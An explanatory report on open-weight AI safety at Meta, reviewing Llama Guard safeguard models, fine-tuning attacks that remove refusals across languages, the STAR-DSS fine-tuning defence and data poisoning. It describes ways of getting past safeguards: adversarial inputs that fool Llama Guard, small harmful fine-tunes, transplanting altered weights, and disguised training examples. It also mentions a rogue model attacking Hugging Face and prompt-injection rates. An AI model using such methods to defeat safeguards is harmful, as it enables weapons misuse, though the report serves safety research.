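# What Jianfeng Chi's safeguard and poisoning research implies for open-weight model safety

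## What is Meta releasing, and how does Jianfeng Chi's research bear on it?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. Since 2023 it has let outsiders download many of these models and run them on their own machines, which most of its American rivals do not allow for their best systems. Supporters think this prevents a few companies from controlling a powerful technology, while critics think it gives dangerous abilities to people whom nobody can supervise once they have the model.

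Jianfeng Chi, a research scientist at Meta, has co-written papers on three subjects this argument depends on: filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, the damage that further training does to a model's refusals, and text that attackers plant in training data.

### Weights, and what a developer gives up by publishing them

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. Together with a fairly short program that runs them, they make up the model. Anyone who has a copy can use it and change it.

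Developers train a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in text, mostly from the web, and each error shifts the weights slightly. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but does not consistently answer questions or decline them. In post-training, the developer trains it on examples and ratings of good behaviour until it follows instructions and refuses, say, to help make a weapon. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller dataset, often by somebody else, such as a law firm that wants better contract drafting. It changes the same weights that post-training changed, so it can also change what the model refuses to do.

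With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs. Users send prompts to those servers and get responses back, so the developer can watch for misuse, suspend an account, add a filter or switch the model off. Nikolaidis, a research engineer at Meta, worked on online monitoring for Muse Spark, one of the company's closed models.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer cannot see how people use the model on their own computers, or control what further training they do and on what data. It can take down its own download page, but it cannot remove the copies people already have. Some companies host open-weight models on their own servers, where they can monitor customers, but a user who dislikes the monitoring can download the model instead.

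Once the weights are released, the licence is the developer's remaining means of control. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, describes the terms of Meta's latest large release in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). Users must accept an acceptable-use policy, products must display "Built with Meta's Muse" branding, and companies that earn more than $20 million a month and deploy the model need a separate agreement. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Such a licence may restrain a company with lawyers, but it will do little to stop an anonymous criminal. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", though Meta's executives use the two loosely. According to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, people who download Meta's smaller August model can alter it but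 do not get everything that went into making it.

### Chi's role and papers

Chi's profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, gives the post at Meta and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Virginia. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for download, shows Chi as a member of Meta's Llama group. These are the papers that matter most for open weights:

- *Llama Guard* (December 2023), on a safeguard model, meaning a separate model that labels prompts and responses safe or unsafe. Chi is third of eleven authors.
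- *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (October 2024), on planted documents whose effects outlast post-training. Chi is fourth of eight.
- *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (October 2024). Chi is last of seven.
- *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (November 2024), which extends the safeguard to images. Chi is first author.
- *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (November 2024), by Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, on a safeguard compressed to 440 megabytes. Chi is eighth of nineteen.
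- *Shape it Up!* (May 2025), on preserving a model's safety during fine-tuning. Chi is third of five.

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has often supervised it, so Chi's share probably varied a lot from paper to paper. The papers report experiments and include no position on whether Meta should publish weights, and Chi has made no known public statement on the question. Any conclusion about release policy is therefore an inference from the results, and Chi may not agree with it.

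### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta made its name in open models with the Llama series, which began in February 2023 and reached Llama 4 in April 2025. For years it was one of the few American technology giants to give away its top models, according to *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*, a New York Times report carried in the Oman Observer. Critics then alleged that benchmark answers had leaked into Llama 4's training data, and Meta reorganised its AI labs. In June 2025, according to *Life After Llama*, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer.

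Wang's team produced Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026 as a closed model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported at the launch that Meta planned to release some version of it under an open licence. Meta resumed open releases on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a family of models that Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) described as small enough for a laptop.

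Two larger models followed in October. Muse Wonder came out on the 12th, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents it as part of the company's most capable series. Outsiders can use it through Meta's servers and its coding product but cannot download it. On the 15th, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights and uses about 42 billion of them at any one step. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model had extra safety post-training and met the release thresholds of Meta's own risk framework. Two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can run it, so a user doesn't need a data centre or a hosting company that might notice what the model is doing.

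Wang described the policy behind the two releases as "We will generally not open-source our most powerful models", and gave "both safety and capabilities" as the reasons. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) takes these remarks from a Bloomberg report. Meta is not known to have changed the policy since.

Wang told Bloomberg before the October releases that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training and that biological risk stood out. TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* gives this as the reason the model stayed closed. Meta's evaluators also could not rule out "high risk" in the chemical and biological domain when they tested Muse Spark without safeguards. Meta uses "high risk" to mean that a model's abilities could contribute substantially to a scenario with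 a catastrophic outcome. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* repeats the finding for a version that reasons at greater length, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* adds cybersecurity for the next version. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower for the longer-reasoning version when it runs as a chat service inside Meta's own app.

"Capabilities" is harder to interpret and may partly reflect a commercial motive. Open release lets rivals copy and adapt a company's core technology, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used to answer that Meta did not depend on selling access to its models. That answer is weaker now that Meta sells access to Muse Wonder.

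### The case for wide release

Zuckerberg set out Meta's case in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. He most fears that capable AI will be concentrated among too few people. He argues that if only one person had a superhuman hacking system, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix the holes in their own systems. He applies the same reasoning to courts, markets and governments, and concludes that safety comes from a balance of power among many people with capable AI. He says defenders such as the police and the military would keep an advantage because they have more computing power and, in some cases, better models.

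He adds that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws and everyone can upgrade to the repaired version. He also cites the recent break-in at Hugging Face. According to GDN Online, a rogue OpenAI model had attacked the company, and because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, its staff had to defend themselves with a Chinese open-weight model. That is good evidence that restrictions can hinder defenders, but one incident cannot show how often they hinder attackers.

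The third strand concerns the national interest. Zuckerberg says that open models will account for a large share of the world's AI use and that the United States should lead in them. He opposes banning foreign open models and wants the US government to loosen the restrictions on training data that he says put American developers at a disadvantage. Wang takes a similar view. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he expects developers in China to use Meta's model.

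Some of Meta's opponents also support openness. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy what it calls Meta's surveillance capitalist business, mocked the essay but agreed with its defence of open source, which it sees as a protection against control by oligarchs.

Much of the essay, though, supports broad access to AI and not the publication of weights in particular. Billions of people could use a capable assistant that never leaves Meta's servers, and The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* observed that the distribution Zuckerberg champions arrives mainly through a Meta product. Zuckerberg calls it most dangerous for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, while Wang holds back the weights of Meta's strongest. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Meta lets customers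 use Muse Wonder even though the model is closed. Publishing the weights would also make users independent of Meta, which could then no longer refuse their requests, monitor their use or withdraw their access.

The comparison with open-source software also has a weak point. A software bug gradually disappears after it is fixed because honest users install the new version, but someone who values a model for its dangerous abilities has good reason to keep the old copy.

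### The case against, and the question of marginal risk

That permanence is central to the critics' case, which the International AI Safety Report sets out in its February 2026 edition. More than a hundred experts prepared the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It credits open-weight models with real benefits for research and business, especially for groups with little money. But it warns that developers cannot recall these models, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that misuse is hard to prevent or trace because it happens where nobody is monitoring. Critics worry about uses such as cyberattacks, biological threats and disinformation.

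Companies with a stake in the outcome have also joined the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, raised concerns with regulators about Chinese open models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that both open and closed models run on, opposed restrictions.

Zuckerberg is more tentative about biology than about other topics in Meta's essay. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble. He would rather control physical materials than knowledge, and if harmful cases begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". That plan is workable for a closed model, because the developer can tighten its filters or withdraw the model within a day. But the developer of an open-weight model can change only the next release, so if the first clear evidence of harm comes from weights that are already public, the adjustment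 will come too late for them.

The best reply to the critics is that a release should be judged by the risk it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the standard version of this idea, called marginal risk, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst should compare what an attacker can do with the open model against what the same attacker could do with a search engine, a textbook, a closed model or weights that are already public, and should count the defences that would hinder the attacker in either case. A model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if the same explanation is available in a library. They found that much earlier research on misuse had not measured this difference.

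The reply applies well to Muse Spark Open. Lambert ranks the model below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models released earlier, and counts more than twenty Chinese models that were better than the best Western ones before the October releases. An attacker who wanted the most capable open weights in October would not have picked Meta's. But general benchmarks do not measure how well a model can help with a pathogen, and a model that is weaker overall might be better at that, or its refusals might be easier to remove. Lambert also finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar quality, so a Western release can matter simply because more people use it.

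The reply weakens as the model gets stronger. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder near the best closed systems in the world, and at that level no public weights would serve as a baseline. Wang has drawn the line at roughly the same level. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases that each add little could together add a lot.

How much an open release adds also depends on which protections come with the weights. This part of the dispute raises three questions that experiments can answer. Meta's reassuring verdict on the hosted Muse Spark relied on safeguards around the model, so the first question is how much a separate safeguard model protects once anyone can run the weights without it. Muse Spark Open relies on refusals trained into the weights, so the second is whether those refusals survive further training by others. The third is whether an attacker who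 plants text on the web today can leave a behaviour in a model that outlasts post-training and reaches everyone who downloads it.

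## How much does a separate safeguard model protect once the weights are public?

Whoever runs an AI system passes prompts and responses through a safeguard model and withholds anything the safeguard labels unsafe. The safeguard's weights are separate from the language model's, so an operator can add a safeguard to almost any language model or just as easily leave it out.

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. The paper *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) found existing tools for moderating website comments and posts a poor fit for chatbots. Those tools enforced fixed policies, ran only on their owners' servers and did not distinguish a user's requests from an AI's answers. The researchers wanted a filter that developers could download and adapt.

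### How Llama Guard works

Llama Guard is a version of Llama 2 7B, the smallest language model in Meta's Llama 2 series, fine-tuned to classify conversations. For each check, the operator's software assembles a single text that contains, in order, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's, a numbered list of hazard categories with descriptions of what each forbids and allows, the conversation, and the required answer format. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the numbers of the violated categories.

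Prompts and responses need separate verdicts because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In one of the team's examples, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

The first version of Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A developer can change them by rewriting the list, without retraining the model. To make this possible, in some training examples the team deleted categories that did not apply to the conversation. In others, they deleted the categories that the conversation violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". The model therefore learned to enforce whatever list the operator supplies. A pharmacy could allow questions about controlled drugs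 that a school would block. An operator could also delete the weapons category, and the filter would then let weapons instructions through.

All this took little data. The team collected 13,997 prompts, each with a response, and trained on three quarters of them. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset and the responses from one of Meta's models. Meta's in-house red team, which usually looks for weaknesses in models, labelled both. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 166 about guns and illegal weapons, the category that also included chemical and biological weapons.

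Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard with a measure that combines recall and precision across every possible threshold, on which a perfect filter scores 1. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the model flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.764 and 0.769. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's tool scored 0.856 and Llama Guard scored 0.847. Llama Guard's score rose to 0.872 when the team added a few examples for each category to its instructions.

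So each company's tool did best on its own definition of harm. ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations that neither tool had trained on, is a fairer comparison. Llama Guard won there too, but only by 0.626 to 0.588. These results show that a small, free model could match the commercial filters of 2023, but they are much weaker evidence of how many harmful answers it would miss in a real product.

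### Images, phones and Llama Guard 4

Meta then extended the design to images with *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024), a model with 11 billion weights fine-tuned on 13 hazard categories, including indiscriminate weapons. On Meta's internal test, it caught 91.6% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones, but it caught only 62.3% of harmful prompts. Chi and colleagues explain that prompts with images are often ambiguous. For example, if someone asks how to buy "this" and the photograph shows several objects, the filter cannot tell which one the person means. OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested for comparison, caught 84.3% of the harmful prompts but also flagged nearly half of the harmless ones.

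Chi and colleagues also attacked their own safeguard. Because Meta had published the model's weights, they assumed that an attacker could study it in full and compute changes to an image or text that would push its verdict towards "safe". Such changes got most harmful prompts past the filter. The safeguard was considerably more robust when it judged responses and the attacker could alter only the prompt, though it still missed more harmful content than it did without an attack. Chi and colleagues consider a fully robust model impossible with today's methods. They describe the main goal as greater safety under "typical and benign usage" and claim only that the safeguard adds a layer of protection against a determined attacker.

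In *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) shrank a safeguard model from 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes so that it could run on phones. They removed a quarter of its layers, stored most weights in four bits each, and cut its output vocabulary from about 128,000 word pieces to the 20 that a verdict requires. On English text, the compressed model was about as accurate as the uncompressed one. But it wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless items, compared with 4.0% for a version with 8 billion weights. In German, the rates were 13.5% and 3.2%. An app maker can use such a filter with a model that runs entirely on a customer's phone, where the conversation never reaches a server.

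Llama Guard 4 followed on 29 April 2025, Hugging Face (2025) reported, alongside two smaller models that detect attempts to manipulate a prompt. It has 12 billion weights and handles text and several images at once. Meta's model card, which Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reproduces, gives these results for harmful responses:

| Test material | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses wrongly flagged |
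|---|---|---|
| English text | 31% | 11% |
| Seven other languages | 57% | 3% |
| Prompts with one image | 59% | 9% |
| Prompts with several images | 39% | 9% |

These miss rates are much higher than the 8.4% reported for Llama Guard 3 Vision in Chi's paper, but the tests must have differed. Meta's card puts Llama Guard 4 ten percentage points ahead of Llama Guard 3 Vision on single images, which implies that the older model caught only about 31% of harmful responses in the newer test. One known difference is that the newer figures count every hazard category equally, however rare. A miss rate therefore depends on the test as well as the safeguard, and an operator whose users write in Hindi or upload photographs should not rely on a figure for English text.

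The scores also come from Meta's own tests, and Llama Guard 4 is now more than a year and a half old. Qwen (2025), the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, has since introduced a rival, Qwen3Guard, and reported state-of-the-art results in English, Chinese and multilingual tests, though it too was evaluating its own product. Llama Guard's figures are best read as evidence of what a free filter could do in spring 2025, and the best filters of late 2026 may well miss less.

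### What two layers add up to

An invented example shows how a safeguard combines with a model's own refusals. Suppose people send a model 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 900 and answers 100, or 10%. A safeguard checks the answers and misses 20% of the harmful ones, so it blocks 80 and lets 20 through. Two mediocre layers have reduced the leak to 2% of requests. The result changes a great deal when either layer is gone:

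| Model's refusals | Safeguard | Harmful answers that reach the user |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Running | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Working | Removed by the operator | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Removed by fine-tuning | Running | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Removed by fine-tuning | Removed by the operator | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |

The developer of a closed model decides which row applies, but whoever runs an open-weight model makes that decision, including a person running it at home.

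Multiplying 10% by 20% is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the safeguard is no more likely to miss an answer because the model was willing to give it. In practice, it probably is more likely to miss those answers. A request disguised as fiction or a chemistry lesson may get past the model's refusals and also produce an answer that looks harmless enough to pass the safeguard. The two models may also miss the same things, since Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning Llama 4 Scout, one of the models it was supposed to protect. If the safeguard's misses included every answer the model was willing to give, all 10% would get through.

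The true figure for the third row could instead be below 20%, because a model without refusals also answers the crudest requests, and a filter may recognise those answers easily. But someone who fine-tunes the model deliberately could also train it to phrase its answers in ways the filter does not recognise. Chi and colleagues found that their safeguard was much easier to fool when the attacker could tamper with the response itself. They considered this hard in practice because an outsider does not normally control what the model writes, but someone who trains the model has a good deal of control over that.

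If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. On a hosted service, those attempts would also produce about four blocked answers, which the host could notice and respond to by suspending the account, but nobody monitors for them on a private computer.

### A filter that operators can decline

The International AI Safety Report warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards, and this is especially true of a separate safeguard model such as Llama Guard. Removing trained-in refusals takes at least some effort, whereas an operator can avoid Llama Guard by not installing it. It therefore restricts only the people who choose to run it, which somebody who wants help with a weapon will not do.

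Defenders of open models can reply that most people who deploy a model are not trying to cause harm. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit coalition that writes industry guidance, describes the many businesses between a model's developer and the public. They adapt models, host them for other developers, or build chatbots and assistants with them. A company with a homework app doesn't want it to give a child advice on self-harm, but may lack the money or staff to build a filter. It can download Llama Guard for free and write its own list of categories of content to flag.

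Honest operators also need protection from other people. Muse Glimmer, Meta's small open-weight model, can use software tools on its user's behalf. In a test where planted instructions try to hijack such a model, attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time, according to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026). The user is the victim of such an attack, so they have good reason to run a filter.

Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* argues that safety tools should themselves be open, because private rules have blind spots that outsiders cannot see or repair. Hugging Face welcomed OpenAI's decision to release safety models with open weights. But anyone who can download a filter can practise against it in private, as Chi and colleagues demonstrated. An operator can reduce that risk by fine-tuning its own version. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard adapts quickly, performing about as well with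 20% of ToxicChat's training data as an ordinary Llama 2 model did with all of it.

Even operators who are willing to run a filter have a reason to loosen it. If one response in 1,000 is harmful and Llama Guard 4 performs as it did on Meta's English test, then out of 10,000 responses it would catch about seven of the ten harmful ones and wrongly block about 1,100 harmless ones. The number of wrongly blocked responses may be lower in practice, because ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than safety-test material, but few businesses would accept a filter that wrongly blocks anywhere near 11% of responses.

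The reply is convincing for everyday harms, because the number of people exposed depends mostly on large, lawful services. It is weak for biological or chemical weapons, because a single capable user could be enough to cause the harm and can avoid every service that has a filter.

### Does Muse Spark Open come with a safeguard model?

When Meta launched the closed Muse Spark, it said it had protected the model at every stage by filtering the training data, training the model for safety and adding "guardrails that run at the product level". Data filtering and safety training affect the weights, so any release of the weights would include their effects. The product-level guardrails presumably stay with Meta's products. It is hard to tell how much these guardrails contributed, because Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* credits a "multi-layered set of mitigations" as a whole with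 addressing the chemical and biological risk.

Muse Spark Open is a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta says in its announcement that tests after the extra safety post-training showed strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured, and refers readers to the model card for detailed results. The announcement doesn't name a separate safeguard model for operators to run, though Meta may recommend one elsewhere.

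Meta's *Llama Protections*, which covers its older models, recommends checking and filtering all model inputs and outputs, and combining several tools because no single guardrail prevents every risk. For Muse Glimmer, NVIDIA tells deployers to "add appropriate guardrails" but does not name any.

An operator could use Llama Guard 4 with Muse Spark Open, since a safeguard need not share the design or weights of the model it checks, but it is uncertain how well this would work. Meta built Muse Spark Open for long coding and agentic tasks, and the model can take in a million tokens, or word pieces, at once. Chi and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 Vision on sequences of 8,192 tokens. If a harmful project is spread over hundreds of steps, a conversation filter might not flag any single message.

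Together AI, Fireworks AI and the other companies that host Muse Spark Open could run such a filter for all their customers. People who download the weights and skip the filter have only the protections that Meta trained into the model. In its announcement, Meta also directs them to software for training the model further.

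## Does a model's own safety training survive further training by others?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can try to train its refusals away. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned open and closed models for only a few steps on a few harmful examples, each pairing a dangerous request with a helpful answer, and the models' refusals broke down.

A business that trains a model further can also weaken its refusals by accident. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), which Chi co-wrote, cites studies in which training on entirely harmless datasets made a model less safe, as did training on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code. A likely reason is that nearly every example in an ordinary dataset shows the model doing what the user asked, so training makes the model more compliant and no examples of refusal counteract this.

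### Damage in one language spreads to others

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, tested whether the damage stays in the language of the harmful examples. Chi was one of two senior advisers on the work. The team fine-tuned copies of two multilingual models, Alibaba's Qwen 2 (7 billion weights) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion), on 100 harmful examples in a single language, then gave the copies harmful requests in nine languages. An answer counted as harmful only if two automatic judges, Llama Guard 3 and a much larger Llama model, both labelled it harmful.

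Training Qwen 2 on English examples also weakened its safety in other languages. Afterward it gave harmful answers to 50.8% of English requests and 48.6% of Chinese ones, up from zero in both cases. In Arabic the share rose from 3.4% to 42.5%. The attacked models kept their ability to answer ordinary questions in several languages, so the attacker loses little by removing the refusals.

Refusal training spreads between languages much less readily than an attack, which can break refusals in all of them with examples in one. Poppi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that teaching a model to refuse in English carries over poorly even to Mandarin Chinese, a language with plenty of training text. A developer may therefore have to train refusals separately in each language.

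To find out why, the researchers scored each weight by multiplying how far the attack had moved it by how strongly the model's behaviour on harmful examples depended on it. Copying the top-scoring 20% of the altered weights into an untouched model was enough to break its refusals across languages. The top-scoring weights for different languages also overlapped heavily. In the copy of Qwen 2 trained on English examples, the English and Chinese sets shared 71.4% of their weights, whereas two random sets of that size would share 20%.

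Freezing the weights that matter for refusals and letting users train only the rest did not work as a defence. When the researchers froze the safety-related weights that the languages shared and repeated the attack, the training changed other weights instead. Copying this second set into the original Qwen 2 produced harmful answers to 30.5% of English requests, compared with 31.7% for the first set, although the two sets had no weights in common. Freezing would be a weak barrier for an open-weight model anyway, since someone training it on their own computer can unfreeze the weights.

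Poppi and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that someone in the open-source community had fine-tuned for Turkish. That version still refused almost all harmful requests. When they copied in the weights from their attack on the original Llama, with no new training, harmful answers rose from 2.9% to 19.4% in Turkish and from 0.9% to 25.7% in English. One person could therefore run the attack once and share the weights with people who use related models.

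Both models were small, and the team tested only one kind of attack. Muse Spark Open has about a hundred times as many weights, which makes it far more expensive to train further. But nothing in these results suggests that its refusals would survive further training any better.

### Filtering the training data

Many customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples to a company that trains it and returns or hosts the result. The company's simplest precaution is to run a safeguard model over those examples before training and discard whatever it flags.

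*Shape it Up!* tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, with a dataset in which every example was harmful. It measured safety as the percentage of responses that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged safe. The original model scored 90.19% on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. Training on the unfiltered data cut the score to 3.27%.

Filtering recovered much of the loss, but the result depended heavily on the filter's miss rate. The tuned model scored 79.23% with IBM's Granite Guardian, which missed 3% of the harmful examples, but only 56.35% with Llama Guard 3, which missed 18%. All the examples that got through either filter were harmful, which helps explain why even a 3% miss rate left a noticeable gap. The researchers caution that the filters learned different definitions of harm, so Llama Guard's worse result may partly reflect a mismatch with this dataset.

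Adding a misleading, harmless-sounding ending to each harmful response raised Granite Guardian's miss rate from 3% to 34% and lowered the tuned model's score to 14.81%. A filter that must keep or discard a whole example will sometimes keep a mostly harmful one because part of it looks fine.

### How the STAR score changes training

The team instead judges each response in pieces. They give the safeguard model the prompt and the first few words of the response, then a few more, and so on to the end. At each point they compare the model's raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" and convert the difference into a probability that the text so far is safe. They call this the STAR score, short for Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response. In one test, the score rose as a response to a request for database-hacking code began with a refusal, dropped sharply when the response turned to harmful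 advice, and rose again when it ended with another refusal.

The score then controls what the model learns from each chunk of text. Training normally minimises a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the words in the example. The new method adds a second term, which measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of the original, safer model. With *s* as the STAR score, the loss for each word in a chunk is:

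*s* × imitation loss + (1 − *s*) × λ × drift

The constant λ sets the overall strength of the drift penalty. Suppose, purely for illustration, that λ is 1, the imitation loss is 2.0 and the drift is 0.4:

| Chunk | STAR score | Imitation term | Drift term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.95 | 0.95 × 2.0 = 1.90 | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 | 1.92 |
| Unsafe | 0.05 | 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 | 0.48 |

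On the safe chunk, the model can reduce its loss almost only by learning to reproduce the text. On the unsafe chunk, most of the loss comes from drift, so training mainly pushes the model back towards its original behaviour. When training starts, the model is still identical to the original, so the drift is zero, and the unsafe chunk has only a twentieth of its normal influence. The drift penalty grows as the model moves away from the original.

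The team compared its method, STAR-DSS, with several earlier defences on the wholly harmful dataset. One of these defences, Deep Token, strongly penalises drift in the first five tokens of a response. HEx-PHI is a second set of harmful requests, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Training method | HEx-PHI safety | AdvBench safety | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.85% | 3.27% | 47.18% |
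| Deep Token | 35.76% | 51.54% | 46.52% |
| Filtering with Granite Guardian | 56.36% | 79.23% | 47.26% |
| STAR-DSS with Granite Guardian | 72.12% | 89.42% | 47.34% |

*Shape it Up!* reports a 20.41% gain for STAR-DSS over filtering, the best earlier defence. That figure matches the average relative improvement on the two safety tests, where the gains were 15.8 and 10.2 percentage points. STAR-DSS also depended less on a good safeguard. When the safeguard's miss rate was higher, the safety score fell by 3.84 points with STAR-DSS and 22.88 with filtering. The advantage was smaller in a more ordinary case, where the researchers mixed a few harmful examples into a set of maths problems and added some trusted safe data. STAR-DSS then scored 97.50% on AdvBench, compared with 94.23% for filtering.

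The researchers also prove an upper limit on the harm. Let *H* be the probability that a model responds harmfully to a prompt from a given collection. Then:

*H*(tuned) ≤ *H*(original) + √(2ε) + δ

Here ε is the average drift over whole responses, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The last term, δ, is the safeguard's worst miss rate at the chosen chunk size. With a 5% rate of harmful responses from the original model, an ε of 0.005 and a δ of 3%, the limit is 5% + 10% + 3%, or 18%. If ε is 0.5, the middle term alone reaches 100%, so the theorem gives no useful limit. Pinsker's inequality, a textbook result, gives a tighter limit for any model that stays equally close to the original, regardless of how it was trained. The theorem is therefore a good reason to keep drift small, but it doesn't guarantee that this method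 will do so.

All of this assumes a provider that controls the training and wants the model to stay safe. The method can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights from removing the refusals, because they can leave the safeguard out. This is equivalent to setting every STAR score to 1, which reduces the formula to ordinary fine-tuning. The method could still help honest users of open models avoid damaging refusals by accident, especially if Meta built it into the training software it recommends.

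### What a developer can build into the weights

The developer has to put any defence against a hostile owner into the weights before release. Chi also co-wrote *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), which describes a way to train models to recover when someone inserts unsafe reasoning at the start of their own reasoning. This makes refusals harder to break by manipulating text, but an attacker who can retrain the model poses a different problem.

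Other researchers have tried to make safety training hard to undo. Poppi and colleagues observed in 2024 that all existing work on this had covered only English, which is a serious gap if examples in any language can undo safety training. Their experiment with frozen weights shows why the task is hard, since an attacker can use any route to a harmful answer that the defender leaves open.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Refusal training teaches a model not to share what it knows, and fine-tuning on a few examples can undo that training. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and teach it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text on dual-use biology out of the pretraining data and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models substantially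 resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, while earlier post-training defences had struggled to last more than a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. This matters for Muse Spark Open because PyTorch describes it as trained to browse the web, and its million-token capacity would let a user give it many papers to work from. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out much of the literature on pathogens without harming most users, but attacking software takes largely the same skills as writing and repairing it.

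OpenAI measured this risk before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level in both areas. They might have added slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models. Such a test doesn't protect the weights, but the developer learns roughly what abilities it would be releasing if every refusal failed, though a later attacker may have better training methods than the testers.

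### What Meta's rules require, and what it has reported

Meta's rules allow a test like OpenAI's. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. Under the framework, Meta rates a model's risk as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". It may release a high-risk model only after adding safeguards and confirming that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta applies these standards to both open and closed releases.

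The evaluators usually give the first rating to a version of the model without safety mitigations. This is a sensible starting point for an open release because it approximates what an attacker would have after removing the refusals. The evaluators also consider how Meta plans to release the model and how its abilities might grow afterwards. For open weights, this ought to include gains from fine-tuning by outsiders. Meta's baseline is strict too. It compares the model with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so the existence of capable Chinese models does not by itself justify a release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues would instead compare a new model with everything already available, including other open weights.

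For Muse Spark Open, Meta applied its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. If the new rules work like those of April, the model could have met the thresholds for release in two ways. Its risk may have been moderate or lower even without safeguards, in which case losing its refusals would not create a catastrophic risk by Meta's standards. Or its risk may have been high before safeguards reduced it, in which case the model meets the thresholds only while those safeguards remain effective.

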